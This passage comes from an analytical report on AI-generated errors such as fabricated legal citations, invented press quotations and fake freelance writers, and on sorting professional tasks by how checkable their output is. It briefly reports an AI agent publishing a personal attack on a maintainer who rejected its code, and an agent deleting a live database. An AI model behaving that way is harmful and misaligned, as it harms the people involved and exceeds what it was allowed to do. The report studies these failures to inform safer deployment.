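Contracts are harder to classify. The other party's lawyer reads the draft, often closely, and has good reason to object to an unfavourable clause. But contracts seldom cite cases, so the lawyer may have nothing to look up. An error is more likely to be a missing exception or a term that two clauses define differently, and both sides can overlook it. It may never surface, or may surface only in a dispute years later. A court would then have to decide what the words mean, and might not ask whether a person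 or a model wrote them.

Charlotin's database can't show how often fabricated citations appear in letters and contracts, because it tracks court decisions and includes such documents only if they become part of a lawsuit. Law firms are better placed to find out, since they could have someone check the authorities cited in a random sample of last year's advice letters. This would take perhaps a few hours per hundred citations, but firms have little reason to publish the results.

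### Have duties to verify helped?

American lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Neither good faith nor reliance on a colleague is a defence. In July 2024 the American Bar Association applied the profession's existing duties to AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Cheong and colleagues summarise the opinion as requiring lawyers to understand the risks of generative AI, verify its output and supervise how others use it.

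Cheong and colleagues count more than 100 orders about AI by American judges. Some ban AI-generated filings, and others require lawyers to disclose AI use. California now requires its courts to have policies on generative AI. Demir also describes two proposals. One in California would make lawyers verify that every authority exists and is accurate, and one in Texas would have whoever signs a filing declare that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

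The number of known cases has kept rising. Pfefferkorn noted in October 2025 that the database had gained dozens of cases since the bar association's opinion, and most of the present total came after that. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that sanctions have not solved the problem. This is good evidence that the duties have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases, but weak evidence that they had no effect, since there might have been many more without them. A fair test would compare courts that adopted a certification rule with similar courts that did not, using a random sample of filings from each. Counting only reported cases could make a successful rule look harmful if the rule prompted judges to check more.

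Requiring lawyers to sign a certificate will probably have a modest effect. One of the drafters in *Withers*, a partner, did not check the AI's output even though her firm's written policy required it and she had attended training that covered AI. In experiments at the Wharton business school, described by Scientific American, feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones made people less likely to follow faulty AI, but did not eliminate the problem. A lawyer who signs a certificate gets no such payment, and may get no feedback until a judge orders them to appear.

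Making opponents responsible for catching fake citations could do more, because they already want to find errors. A lawyer who may forfeit fees for missing a fake citation, as happened in *Noland*, has a reason to spend an hour looking. A Minnesota court quoted by ABA Journal went further and treated a basic check of the other side's cases as part of a lawyer's job. Wilkinson calls punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate a slippery slope, and the cost falls on clients who did nothing wrong. This approach also offers no protection when the opponent has no lawyer.

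Courts could ask for evidence instead of a promise. Munoz's lawyer stopped defending the invented case as soon as the judges required a copy from an official source. If every citation had to include a link to the judgment in a recognised database, the filer would have to find the case first. The source of the copy matters because the lawyers in *Mata* answered a similar demand by filing judgments that ChatGPT had written. This rule wouldn't catch real cases that don't support the argument, which make up a large share of the list.

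Even being caught may not stop a lawyer from citing fabricated authorities again. Kathleen Wilson, who drafted the plaintiff's brief in *Withers*, apologised to Aycock in January 2026. Two months later she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes.

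## Corrections and retractions in journalism

A newspaper's main check on a story is an editor's reading before publication. The person quoted has the strongest reason to find a false quotation, but usually doesn't see the story until it is published. Reporters often avoid showing sources a draft because a source may try to take back an embarrassing remark. In court, by contrast, the opposing side receives a brief before the judge rules on it.

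A complaint after publication therefore comes too late for people who have already read the story. In the formula for expected harm, it can reduce the loss from each escaped error but not the number of escaped errors. How much it helps depends on who notices and how soon.

### The Ars Technica quotations

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent, and the account had then published an attack on him. The story cited his blog, where he had described the episode, but quoted sentences he had never written.

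Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces an explanation by Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible. He was in bed with COVID and a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's latest post to a draft from the day before. He tried to extract verbatim passages with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, but it refused to process the post, which described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. He mistook the paraphrase for quotations and put it in the story without checking it against the blog.

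Comparing the quotations with Shambaugh's post would have taken a few minutes at most, since the post was only a couple of pages long, and searching it for each quoted sentence would have been even quicker. An editor reading for sense had little chance of spotting the problem. One of the invented sentences, "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale", was something Shambaugh could plausibly have written. The story's second author, Kyle Orland, had trusted Edwards to supply accurate quotations, so his byline did not mean that a second person had checked them.

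Shambaugh found the story himself and complained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the quotations had never existed and that Ars Technica had not contacted him. Some of the site's readers noticed the problem too. Shambaugh guessed that ChatGPT had made up the quotations because his blog blocks AI tools. If Edwards's account is right, the model had the full text and the error occurred anyway, so giving a model the source does not guarantee accurate quotations.

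Ars Technica took the story down the same Friday, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. That Sunday, Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) called the quotations a serious failure and said that a review of recent work had found no other problems. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports that the site later fired Edwards.

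The site already banned AI-generated material unless it was labelled and included for demonstration. Edwards said that he and Orland had written the article themselves, and that he had wanted AI only to collect quotations. Using AI this way can put a false quotation into a story that a person wrote, but a reporter can easily see it as clerical work that the ban doesn't cover.

### A reader, an organisation and a rival newspaper

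The New York Times made a similar error two months later and took much longer to correct it. On 14 April 2026 it quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, calling members who had left for the governing Liberals "turncoats" who should resign their seats that night. According to The Walrus' *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026), a reader called Iris asked the reporter the next day where the quotation came from. She had looked for it in Poilievre's speeches from March, when he had supposedly said it, and could not find it.

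The correction appeared on 1 May, 16 days after her question. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, the editors explained that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked it. The Times replaced the false quotation with a milder remark from a speech in April. By then, as The Walrus points out, most people who would ever read the article had seen the original version.

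Poilievre had a large staff and an obvious interest in what the paper said about him, but the first known query came from a member of the public. He may not have seen the article, or may not have minded. Politicians have little reason to complain about a false quotation that matches their views, so people who are misquoted are more likely to report damaging inventions than flattering or harmless ones.

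In May 2026 the Norwegian online newspaper Nettavisen attributed a remark about plastic ketchup sachets to Anja Bakken Riise, a former leader of the environmental organisation Framtiden i våre hender. The organisation objected, and the reporter confirmed that the quotation was an AI jumble. Nettavisen removed it the same day.

The Norwegian press's ethics committee ruled against Nettavisen on 28 October. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reports in *Nettavisen felt i PFU for KI-generert sitat* that the committee found a breach of the duty to check information and considered the error too serious for a quick correction to make up for it. The committee also said that press ethics do not distinguish between content from people and content from AI. The ruling came five months after the error, too late to help the original readers, but it gives other editors a reason to check AI-generated content.

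Other newspapers in the same group published the quotation after Nettavisen had removed it. The committee criticised the follow-up but held each editor responsible for their own paper. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, describes the same problem at the Norwegian news agency NTB. NTB had quoted a foreword, supposedly signed by a security director named Håkon Berg, from a report by the telecoms company Telenor. Telenor has never had a security director of that name, and its chief executive signed the real foreword. NTB withdrew the story the same morning, but two weeks later some newspapers still had it online. Correcting the original story doesn't automatically correct the copies, just as correcting one clinical note may leave an invented allergy in the patient's other records.

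A May 2026 article in the Danish newspaper Berlingske about the cost of clean drinking water quoted three experts. A journalist at a competing newspaper, Information, could not find two of them, and the third was real but had never spoken to Berlingske. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reports in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* that Berlingske sent the employee responsible home and arranged for an outside consultant to review their other articles. The employee had used the paper's own AI tool in a way its guidelines forbid.

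### A freelance writer with no payment details

When a journalist's source is invented, there is no one to complain about a false quotation. In May 2025 the magazine Wired published a feature about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft. The freelance writer used the name Margaux Blanchard, and the people in the story appear to have been invented.

Wired's editors noticed nothing wrong while editing the story. According to Tobitt in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, they became suspicious only when the writer couldn't supply the details for Wired's payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor ran the story through two AI detectors, which both rated it as likely human-written. After more correspondence and research, Wired concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. It admitted that the story had not been properly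 fact-checked or read by a more senior editor, as first-time contributors' work generally should be.

The payment system worked as a check because it required the writer to identify themselves, and a well-written feature didn't help with that. Similarly, the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a column by a fake author in 2026 when the name on the invoice did not match the author's, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases kept by the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). An outlet that doesn't pay its contributors, or pays them without asking for identification, has no such check.

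Wired removed the feature two weeks after publishing it, but said in its note only that the article did not meet its editorial standards. Other editors could not tell from this that they should check their own contributors. In August, Blanchard was still using links to earlier articles to win new work, as Tobitt (2025) describes in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*.

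Blanchard sent one pitch that month to Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new publication called Dispatch. It proposed a report from Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly train with human remains. Furedi could find no trace of the town. He asked for the public records requests that Blanchard claimed to have made, and Blanchard replied without addressing this. Furedi then alerted Press Gazette, which found Blanchard's work in at least six publications. Business Insider took down two first-person essays within three hours of hearing from Press Gazette. They had been online for about four months.

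Another editor accidentally tested Blanchard while rejecting a pitch. The editor made up an example of the kind of person a good article might include, and Blanchard replied with a plan to interview that person.

Blanchard never answered Press Gazette's questions, so AI's role is inferred from the texts and emails. A dishonest writer could have invented all of this without AI, though probably more slowly.

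### Five newsroom tasks

These cases involve different tasks, and a newsroom can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Task | What can settle whether the text is right | Who can check it before publication | Who might object afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a saved recording | The recording | The reporter or a colleague with the file | The speaker |
| Summarising one's own article | The article | The writer | Readers who compare the two |
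| Quoting a public document | The document | Anyone | Its author or any reader |
| Quoting an unrecorded interview | At best, the reporter's notes | The reporter, or someone who calls the person quoted | The person quoted, without proof |
| Describing a person who may not exist | Proof of identity | An editor who asks for it | Nobody, if the person is invented |

Checking a full transcript of an hour-long interview takes about an hour, but a reporter who uses three quotations needs to replay only those passages. Writers can also easily check a summary of their own article, because they already know what it should contain. Small errors can still get through when nobody looks closely. Columbia Journalism Review reports that evening roundups produced with an AI tool at the Sacramento Bee have mixed up the days of the week.

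Quotations from public documents are nearly as easy to check, but the errors at Ars Technica and NTB were both in such quotations. The documents protect readers only if someone checks the quotations against them before publication. A model can also make errors without inventing any words. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of AI tools on reporting tasks, warns that models with access to documents may still make confident claims that go beyond them.

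Using a model is riskier when the interview was not recorded. If a reporter asks it to tidy up rough notes, it may turn a paraphrase into a direct quotation, and the reporter may not remember the exact words well enough to notice. The person quoted may not remember them either, and if they do object, there is no recording to settle the dispute. Such errors would seldom lead to a retraction, so their absence from the cases above is not evidence that they are rare.

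A quotation can match its source exactly and still mislead, because the person quoted may not exist. Qwoted is an American service that connects journalists with experts. Waugh (2026) reports in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* that it has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts who appear not to exist, use AI to write their answers or comment on subjects they know nothing about. One of them, a finance expert called James Allen, had appeared dozens of times in outlets such as CBS News and the New York Post. A reporter who compared such a quotation with the expert's email would have found every word correct. Asking for a video call would be a better check, although convincing fake video would weaken it. One magazine editor who had rejected Blanchard began asking writers for identification from the people they interviewed.

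### Deloitte's report and one expert reader

Outside journalism, catching errors in published work can depend even more on who happens to read it. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for about A$440,000. The report cited a nonexistent book, which it attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. Her colleague Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the citation because he had never heard of the book and its title was outside her field.

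Rudge found other invented references and told the press. In October the department published a revised version that removed them and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The new version disclosed the use of generative AI, and Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

Both Deloitte and the department could have looked up the references before publication. Rudge didn't need to, because he knew Crawford's work. If the report had cited an invented book by someone he had never heard of, he might not have noticed.

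An error is also more likely to be reported when it reaches more readers. Suppose that one reader in 50,000 would notice a particular false quotation and report it. A newspaper article with 100,000 readers would then have about an 86% chance of at least one report, while a government document with 500 readers would have a 1% chance. Specialist readers are more likely to notice errors, as Rudge did, but a small audience may not include the right specialist. A large audience also means that more people read the error before anyone corrects it.

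### How often published news contains errors

Press Gazette's list can't give an error rate because, like Charlotin's list of court decisions, it includes only cases that somebody caught. It also includes articles with no known false statement. The Australian site Crikey, for example, took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT during editing, against the site's policy. Well-known outlets have more readers to spot their errors and attract more coverage when they make them, so the list is probably a poor guide to small local papers.

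For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram. However, the program flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly any could have involved ChatGPT, so false alarms probably account for little of the total.

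The researchers then reviewed 100 of the AI-generated articles and 100 of the human-written ones. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. These errors were in newspaper articles and had got past whatever editing the papers did, whereas the EBU's figures are for AI assistants.

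AI alone may not explain the gap between 41 and 5. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% at larger ones. Small papers often have fewer editors, so they may publish more errors of every kind. A fairer comparison would use articles on the same topics from the same newspapers.

Human-written articles may contain most of the errors despite their lower error rate, because most articles are still written by humans. If the reviewed articles are typical, 1,000 newspaper articles would include about 21 AI-generated ones with a false claim and about 45 human-written ones. These estimates exclude mixed articles, which the researchers did not review for errors. The estimate of 45 is very uncertain because it is based on only 5 errors in 100 articles, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 100.

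Readers usually can't tell which articles deserve extra suspicion. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only 7 disclosed the use of AI.

The share of AI-written news has probably grown since then. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, a share that had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. That figure covers the whole web, and newspapers may have changed more slowly.

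The audit could also miss errors like the one at Ars Technica. If Edwards and Orland wrote the article themselves, as Edwards said, a detector could well classify it as human-written despite the invented quotations. Some of the false claims in the human group may therefore have come from AI.

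## A way of sorting tasks by risk before deployment

A hospital or law firm about to use a model for a new task usually doesn't know how often the model will be wrong or how many errors its staff will catch, so it can't use the formula for expected harm. But people who know the work can answer four questions about the task in advance. The answers will show which checks would work without special effort and what to change before anyone relies on the model, though they won't give a rate of harm.

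### Four questions about a task

Can an external record show whether the output is right, and how much time, skill and access does checking it require? The answer differs between a lawyer with a commercial database and someone with an incomplete free one. The record must come from somewhere other than the model, and it may verify only part of a document. For example, a judgment can confirm that a quotation is accurate without showing whether the lawyer overlooked a later precedent.

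A task's risk depends partly on who checks the output before it can do harm. Requiring a signature does not ensure that anyone checks the output. A reviewer needs a motive to find errors, enough time, access to the record, and information that did not come from the model or an earlier reviewer. The lawyers in *Withers* had a strong motive to find errors, but nobody looked up the citations. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment had the patients' own words on the screen and still missed most of the planted errors. An employer should assume that a reviewer's catch rate is low until someone has measured it.

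A task's risk depends partly on whether someone would notice an escaped error while it can still be reversed. Noticing an error and being able to reverse it are separate conditions. When Replit's agent deleted a live database, the loss was immediately obvious, but only a backup made it reversible. An invented aspirin allergy in a patient's record takes seconds to delete, but nobody knows it is false.

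Tasks can be sorted by how large a loss an error would cause and who would bear it. The larger the loss, the fewer errors that reviewers miss an employer can tolerate. Who bears the loss matters because, in Huang and colleagues' theory, workers check only as much as their own stake justifies. If patients or readers bear most of it, the employer has to give reviewers another reason to check, such as an audit.

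### Four classes of task

The answers to the first three questions put each task in one of four classes. A quick way to find the class is to imagine what would happen if the professional approved a wrong output without reading it. The task is automatic if a program would stop the error, look-up if nothing would happen but an existing record would have exposed it, counterparty if an outsider would notice it after release, and unchecked if nothing would happen and nobody could have found it. The size of the loss doesn't change the class, but it determines how strict the controls have to be.

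A task belongs to the automatic class if a program compares every output with something the model did not write, and if people can undo any errors the program misses before those errors do lasting harm. An employer can test the program by planting known errors in good outputs. If the program catches all of 30 planted errors, its catch rate for errors of that kind is probably above 90%. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes of the model now in use, because Iyengar found that the same tests can miss far more of a stronger model's errors. The employer should therefore repeat the test whenever the model changes. It should also release new work to a few users first and keep the old version ready.

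In the look-up class, a record settles the main claims and a qualified person could consult it with reasonable effort, but nothing forces anyone to do so. The controls make checking easier and more likely. Software should show the source passage itself beside each claim, because when GPT-5 approved wrong page references in Verma's test, it often invented support for them. A firm can require a link to every judgment, and a newsroom can keep its recordings.

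Tasks in this class also need a sampling audit, in which someone other than the original reviewer compares a random selection of finished outputs with the record. If 15 of 300 outputs contain an error, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Checking 300 outputs at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, whether the organisation produced 3,000 outputs that year or 300,000.

A task is in the counterparty class if an outsider has a reason to look for errors, sees every output and can get an error corrected by pointing it out, but only after release. The employer should look up the claims before release and treat the outsider as a backup, because by the time an opponent finds an invented case, the lawyer has lost credibility and the court has lost time. The employer also needs a fast way to issue corrections, including to anyone who has copied the text, as Norwegian newspapers had copied NTB's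 story. Before relying on a counterparty, the employer should make sure that one exists and can check the output. An opponent without a lawyer may have no way to check a citation, and if the model invents a person, there is no real person to complain.

All other tasks are in the unchecked class. Either no record can show whether the output is correct, or nobody able to use the record will see the output in time, so the model's own accuracy is the only protection. The best control is to create what is missing, which moves the task to another class. For example, a clinic can keep the recording, a reporter can phone the person quoted, and a programmer can give an agent a copy of the database to work on. If no such step is possible, the employer should not deploy the model unless the possible loss is trivial or tests on mock cases, such as the scripted consultations that Fox and colleagues used,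 show an acceptable error rate.

### Twelve tasks in four professions

The table sorts three tasks from each profession. Each entry assumes the working arrangements described in it.

| Profession | Task | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Writing the late-fee function, with thorough tests | Automatic | The tests run every time, and the company can refund a wrong fee |
| Programming | Writing a script that draws one chart for a board meeting | Look-up | Someone could recompute the totals from the data, but probably nobody will |
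| Programming | Changing a live database through an agent, without a backup | Unchecked | The change takes effect before anyone sees it, and no copy of the old data exists |
| Law | Summarising a published judgment for a colleague | Look-up | The judgment settles every claim, but the colleague may not open it |
| Law | Drafting a court brief | Counterparty | The opponent and the judge can look up each citation after filing |
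| Law | Advising a client to accept a settlement | Unchecked | The client cannot judge the advice, and settling ends the dispute |
| Medicine | Drafting a reply to a patient's message | Look-up | The message and chart are at hand, but reviewers often skim |
| Medicine | Writing a letter to a patient about the patient's own history | Counterparty | The patient knows the history and has a reason to correct it |
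| Medicine | Writing a visit note when the clinic deletes the audio | Unchecked | After the visit, only two people's memories can expose an error |
| Journalism | Transcribing a saved interview | Look-up | The recording settles the wording if someone replays it |
| Journalism | Quoting a public document | Counterparty | The author or any reader can compare the two after publication |
| Journalism | Turning notes of an unrecorded interview into quotations | Unchecked | The speaker can object but cannot prove anything |

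Each of the four professions has a task in the unchecked class, and only the late-fee function qualifies for the automatic class. A hospital that approved "AI for coding" because it considered coding safe would also have approved the agent working on the live database.

Some of these placements are better supported than others. An experiment tested the review of message drafts, and court rulings describe what happens to false citations in briefs. The placement of settlement advice rests on reasoning alone, because nobody has published a count of errors in such letters. Several tasks also have parts that belong in different classes. In the settlement letter, for example, the cited cases are in the look-up class but the advice is not, so a firm could let a model find the cases and have a lawyer write the recommendation.

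The classes do not rank tasks by harm. Drafting messages is in the look-up class, yet a draft that misses a blood clot can kill. An unchecked misquotation about a village fête, by contrast, will hurt hardly anyone. An employer with limited time should start with the tasks where checks are weak and an error could cause a large loss.

### One model, two summaries

Suppose the same model summarises 1,000 published judgments for a law firm and 1,000 consultations for a clinic, and 50 summaries in each set contain a serious error. The model is equally accurate at both tasks, so any difference in harm must have a cause other than accuracy.

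One of the legal summaries reports that the court awarded lost profits, when it refused them. The judgment is a complete record to check against, because it is the text the model was summarising. Checking one claim takes a few minutes, and reading the whole judgment for omissions might take half an hour. The colleague who asked for the summary has a motive to check it, since the case may end up in a brief under their name. If they don't, the error may mislead a client, but anyone who opens the judgment next year can still find it. If the firm displays the relevant passage beside each claim and its lawyers catch 80% of the 50 errors, they will miss ten.

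One of the clinic's summaries says that a patient is taking a blood thinner, but she told the doctor that she had stopped. The clinic has deleted the audio, so the doctor, who reads the summary after several more appointments, can only compare it with memory. The pharmacy's record shows a current prescription, which seems to confirm the mistake. If doctors catch 30% of such errors, they miss 35 of the 50. The first sign of this error may be a stroke, and the patient bears nearly all of the loss.

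The clinic misses three and a half times as many errors as the firm, and no later reader can find them by checking. A better model wouldn't quickly close the gap. If it made only 25 errors on the visits and still made 50 on the judgments, the clinic would still miss 17 or 18, compared with the firm's ten.

Keeping the audio would move the visit note to the look-up class. The clinic could show the doctor the words behind each line of the note, and an auditor could check a sample later. A recording is still a less complete record than a judgment. It doesn't capture a swollen ankle that the doctor saw but didn't mention, or the answer to a question nobody asked. Keeping recordings also reduces patients' privacy. With patients' consent, a clinic could keep a random tenth of its recordings for audits. It could then estimate the error rate, but most individual errors would remain undetectable.

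### Utah's staged release

Utah is applying several of these controls to a higher-stakes task than writing a summary. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

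The short list limits the harm at every stage, but each stage also protects patients in a different way. For the first 100, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, safety depends on errors being reversible. Many are, as when a cream irritates the skin and the patient stops using it. A weekly sample mainly shows whether the system is getting worse, and protects few of the patients whose prescriptions fall outside it.

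The early stages also measure the error rate, but only roughly. If the physician finds no harmful prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, the upper limit is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every harmful prescription. If physicians notice only a third, as in the experiment with message drafts, the limits rise to about 9% and 1.8%. The check would be more independent if the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

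This kind of review is most likely to miss errors of omission. For example, doctors generally avoid prescribing retinoid creams, a common acne treatment, during pregnancy. If the AI fails to ask about pregnancy, the reviewing physician will see nothing wrong in the record. The review should therefore include a list of questions that the AI must have asked.

An older Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, follows a similar plan. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence of safety with blood pressure drugs. But if 10 of the next 1,000 renewals are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing them all.

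Completing a set number of cases is a weak reason to relax a check unless the results were good. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may propose benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator must approve them, and the state publishes the agreement. The state's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised, and the office has met with the board to discuss its concerns.

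### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

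Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems whose use is on the list. A system can qualify if it

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it; or
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

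A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or health. The maker decides whether an exemption applies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that exempt systems must still be registered, although the 2026 changes reduced the information required.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies these rules to many examples. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Many of the examples concern courts and lawyers, and the table uses four tools from that part of the guidelines to compare the two ways of sorting.

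| Tool | Draft EU guidelines | Class under the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments for a judge | High-risk | Counterparty, since the losing side can appeal |
| Helps a lawyer prepare court documents | Not on the list | Counterparty |
| Transcribes court hearings | Not on the list | Look-up if the court keeps the audio, otherwise unchecked |
| Searches a public case database and summarises decisions | On the list but exempt | Look-up |

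The Commission acknowledges that transcription errors may affect people's fundamental rights, but leaves transcription off the list because its purpose is only to record. The classification is the same whether or not the court keeps the audio. Lawyers' tools are not on the list because lawyers do not act for the court. This boundary is less clear in practice because a judge may copy a lawyer's brief, as the trial judge did in *H. C. v. Contreras*.

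Requiring a person to approve the output also doesn't take a use off the list or, by itself, make the system low-risk, although the person's role can help to show that an exemption applies. The Commission's caution is justified, even though it seems to conflict with a method that sorts tasks by their checks. Reviewers miss many errors, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has an incentive to exaggerate how well they check. For the same reasons, anyone using the four questions should give a human reviewer no credit unless the reviewer's catch rate has been measured.

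The Act also classifies whole systems, whereas the table classifies twelve individual tasks. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system as high-risk. That may be a reasonable rule for a seller, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which tasks to allow.

Visit notes and news stories do not appear to fit any of the eight areas, though some medical software will count as a regulated product. The list is best read as a partial answer to the question about loss, because it identifies decisions that can seriously harm people, such as refusing someone a job or a benefit. It does not cover how likely anyone is to catch an error.

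### The FDA's test of independent review

American rules for medical software come closer to addressing who checks the output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition, set out in the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. This is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when treating a patient. Software that advises patients directly can't qualify, because the exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals.

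Developers have struggled to meet this condition. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version of the guidance seemed to require so much disclosure that compliance was virtually impossible. The 2026 version is looser in one respect, as the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will not enforce its device rules against software merely because it gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. But the National Law Review reports that the FDA will now also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Urgency matters because a doctor with thirty seconds to decide has no real opportunity to review the software's reasons, however clearly they are presented.

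The FDA's condition covers whether doctors have access to the record and, under the new wording, time to check the software's advice, but it doesn't establish whether they will check it. In the Pakistan trial, flawed advice misled physicians who had both time and training. Software that meets the condition therefore belongs in the look-up class at best. A developer could provide stronger evidence by giving typical users a set of recommendations, some with planted errors, and reporting the share of flawed ones they rejected.

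### Sorting by output, failure or use

Other schemes start from what the AI produces. Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025), in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*, describe the basis for a planned recommendation from the engineers' association IEEE. They divide AI output into simulated perceptions (such as a fake video), knowledge, decisions or plans, and control tokens (outputs such as passwords or commands that act directly on a system). They also argue that the EU's broad areas of use include some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones.

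Control tokens are a useful category because a command may run before anyone sees it. Tong and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that is normally low-risk but produces a command that wipes data, much as happened at Replit. Their knowledge category, however, is too broad for sorting professional tasks because it includes both an invented court case and an invented allergy. They advise users to verify important information of this kind with trusted sources. A lawyer can do that in a minute, but a doctor whose clinic has deleted the recording may have no trusted source to consult.

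Li and colleagues sorted their 499 incidents by 14 kinds of failure, in four groups, and by 41 kinds of harm. Their list can help testers decide which errors to plant in a test, but it is less useful for predicting where unseen harm will occur, because it is built from incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The databases they used also define an incident as a single event, so harm that accumulates slowly is unlikely to appear. Errors in tasks that nobody checks will be especially rare in the databases, so an employer who used the list to rank tasks might mistake unchecked tasks for safe ones.

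The framework of Piorkowski and colleagues is the closest to the four questions. It separates the risks of a model from those of its use and its context. The context includes who will use the output and what they will put it into, but an employer also needs to know whether that person would notice an error.

### Will better models make checks unnecessary?

Models are improving quickly, and some tasks will become safe enough without a check. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% on two tasks, one with no check and one with a check that catches 90% of errors. The escape rate falls from 10% to 1% on the unchecked task and from 1% to 0.1% on the checked one. The unchecked task is now as safe as the checked one used to be.

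The gap between the tasks may also narrow, because checks tend to catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. If the catch rate falls to 69%, as it did for GPT-4o's code in Iyengar's comparison, 0.31% of outputs on the checked task contain an error the check missed. The check then makes the task about three times safer instead of ten. So the objection is partly right, though one reason is that the remaining errors are harder to find.

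An employer still has to check that the error rate has fallen on its own task. This is easy for citations: Liu and colleagues looked them up and found that GPT-5.1 invented more cases than an older model. Checking visit notes requires either saved recordings or mock consultations. A better model is therefore a good reason to measure again and possibly relax a control, but not to delete the records needed for measuring.

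### More output than anyone can read

Models can also produce work faster than people can check it. In the simulation mentioned earlier, doctors took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would spend almost two hours editing, and many would skim. If reviewers don't have time to check the work, the task belongs in the unchecked class, even if the written procedure requires review.

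Programs can handle large volumes of checking much better than people can, as Bun's tests did during its translation. They can do part of the checking in other fields too, such as confirming that cited cases exist, which leaves lawyers more time to read them. But false alarms also take up reviewers' time, so a program that raises several for every real error may make the overload worse.

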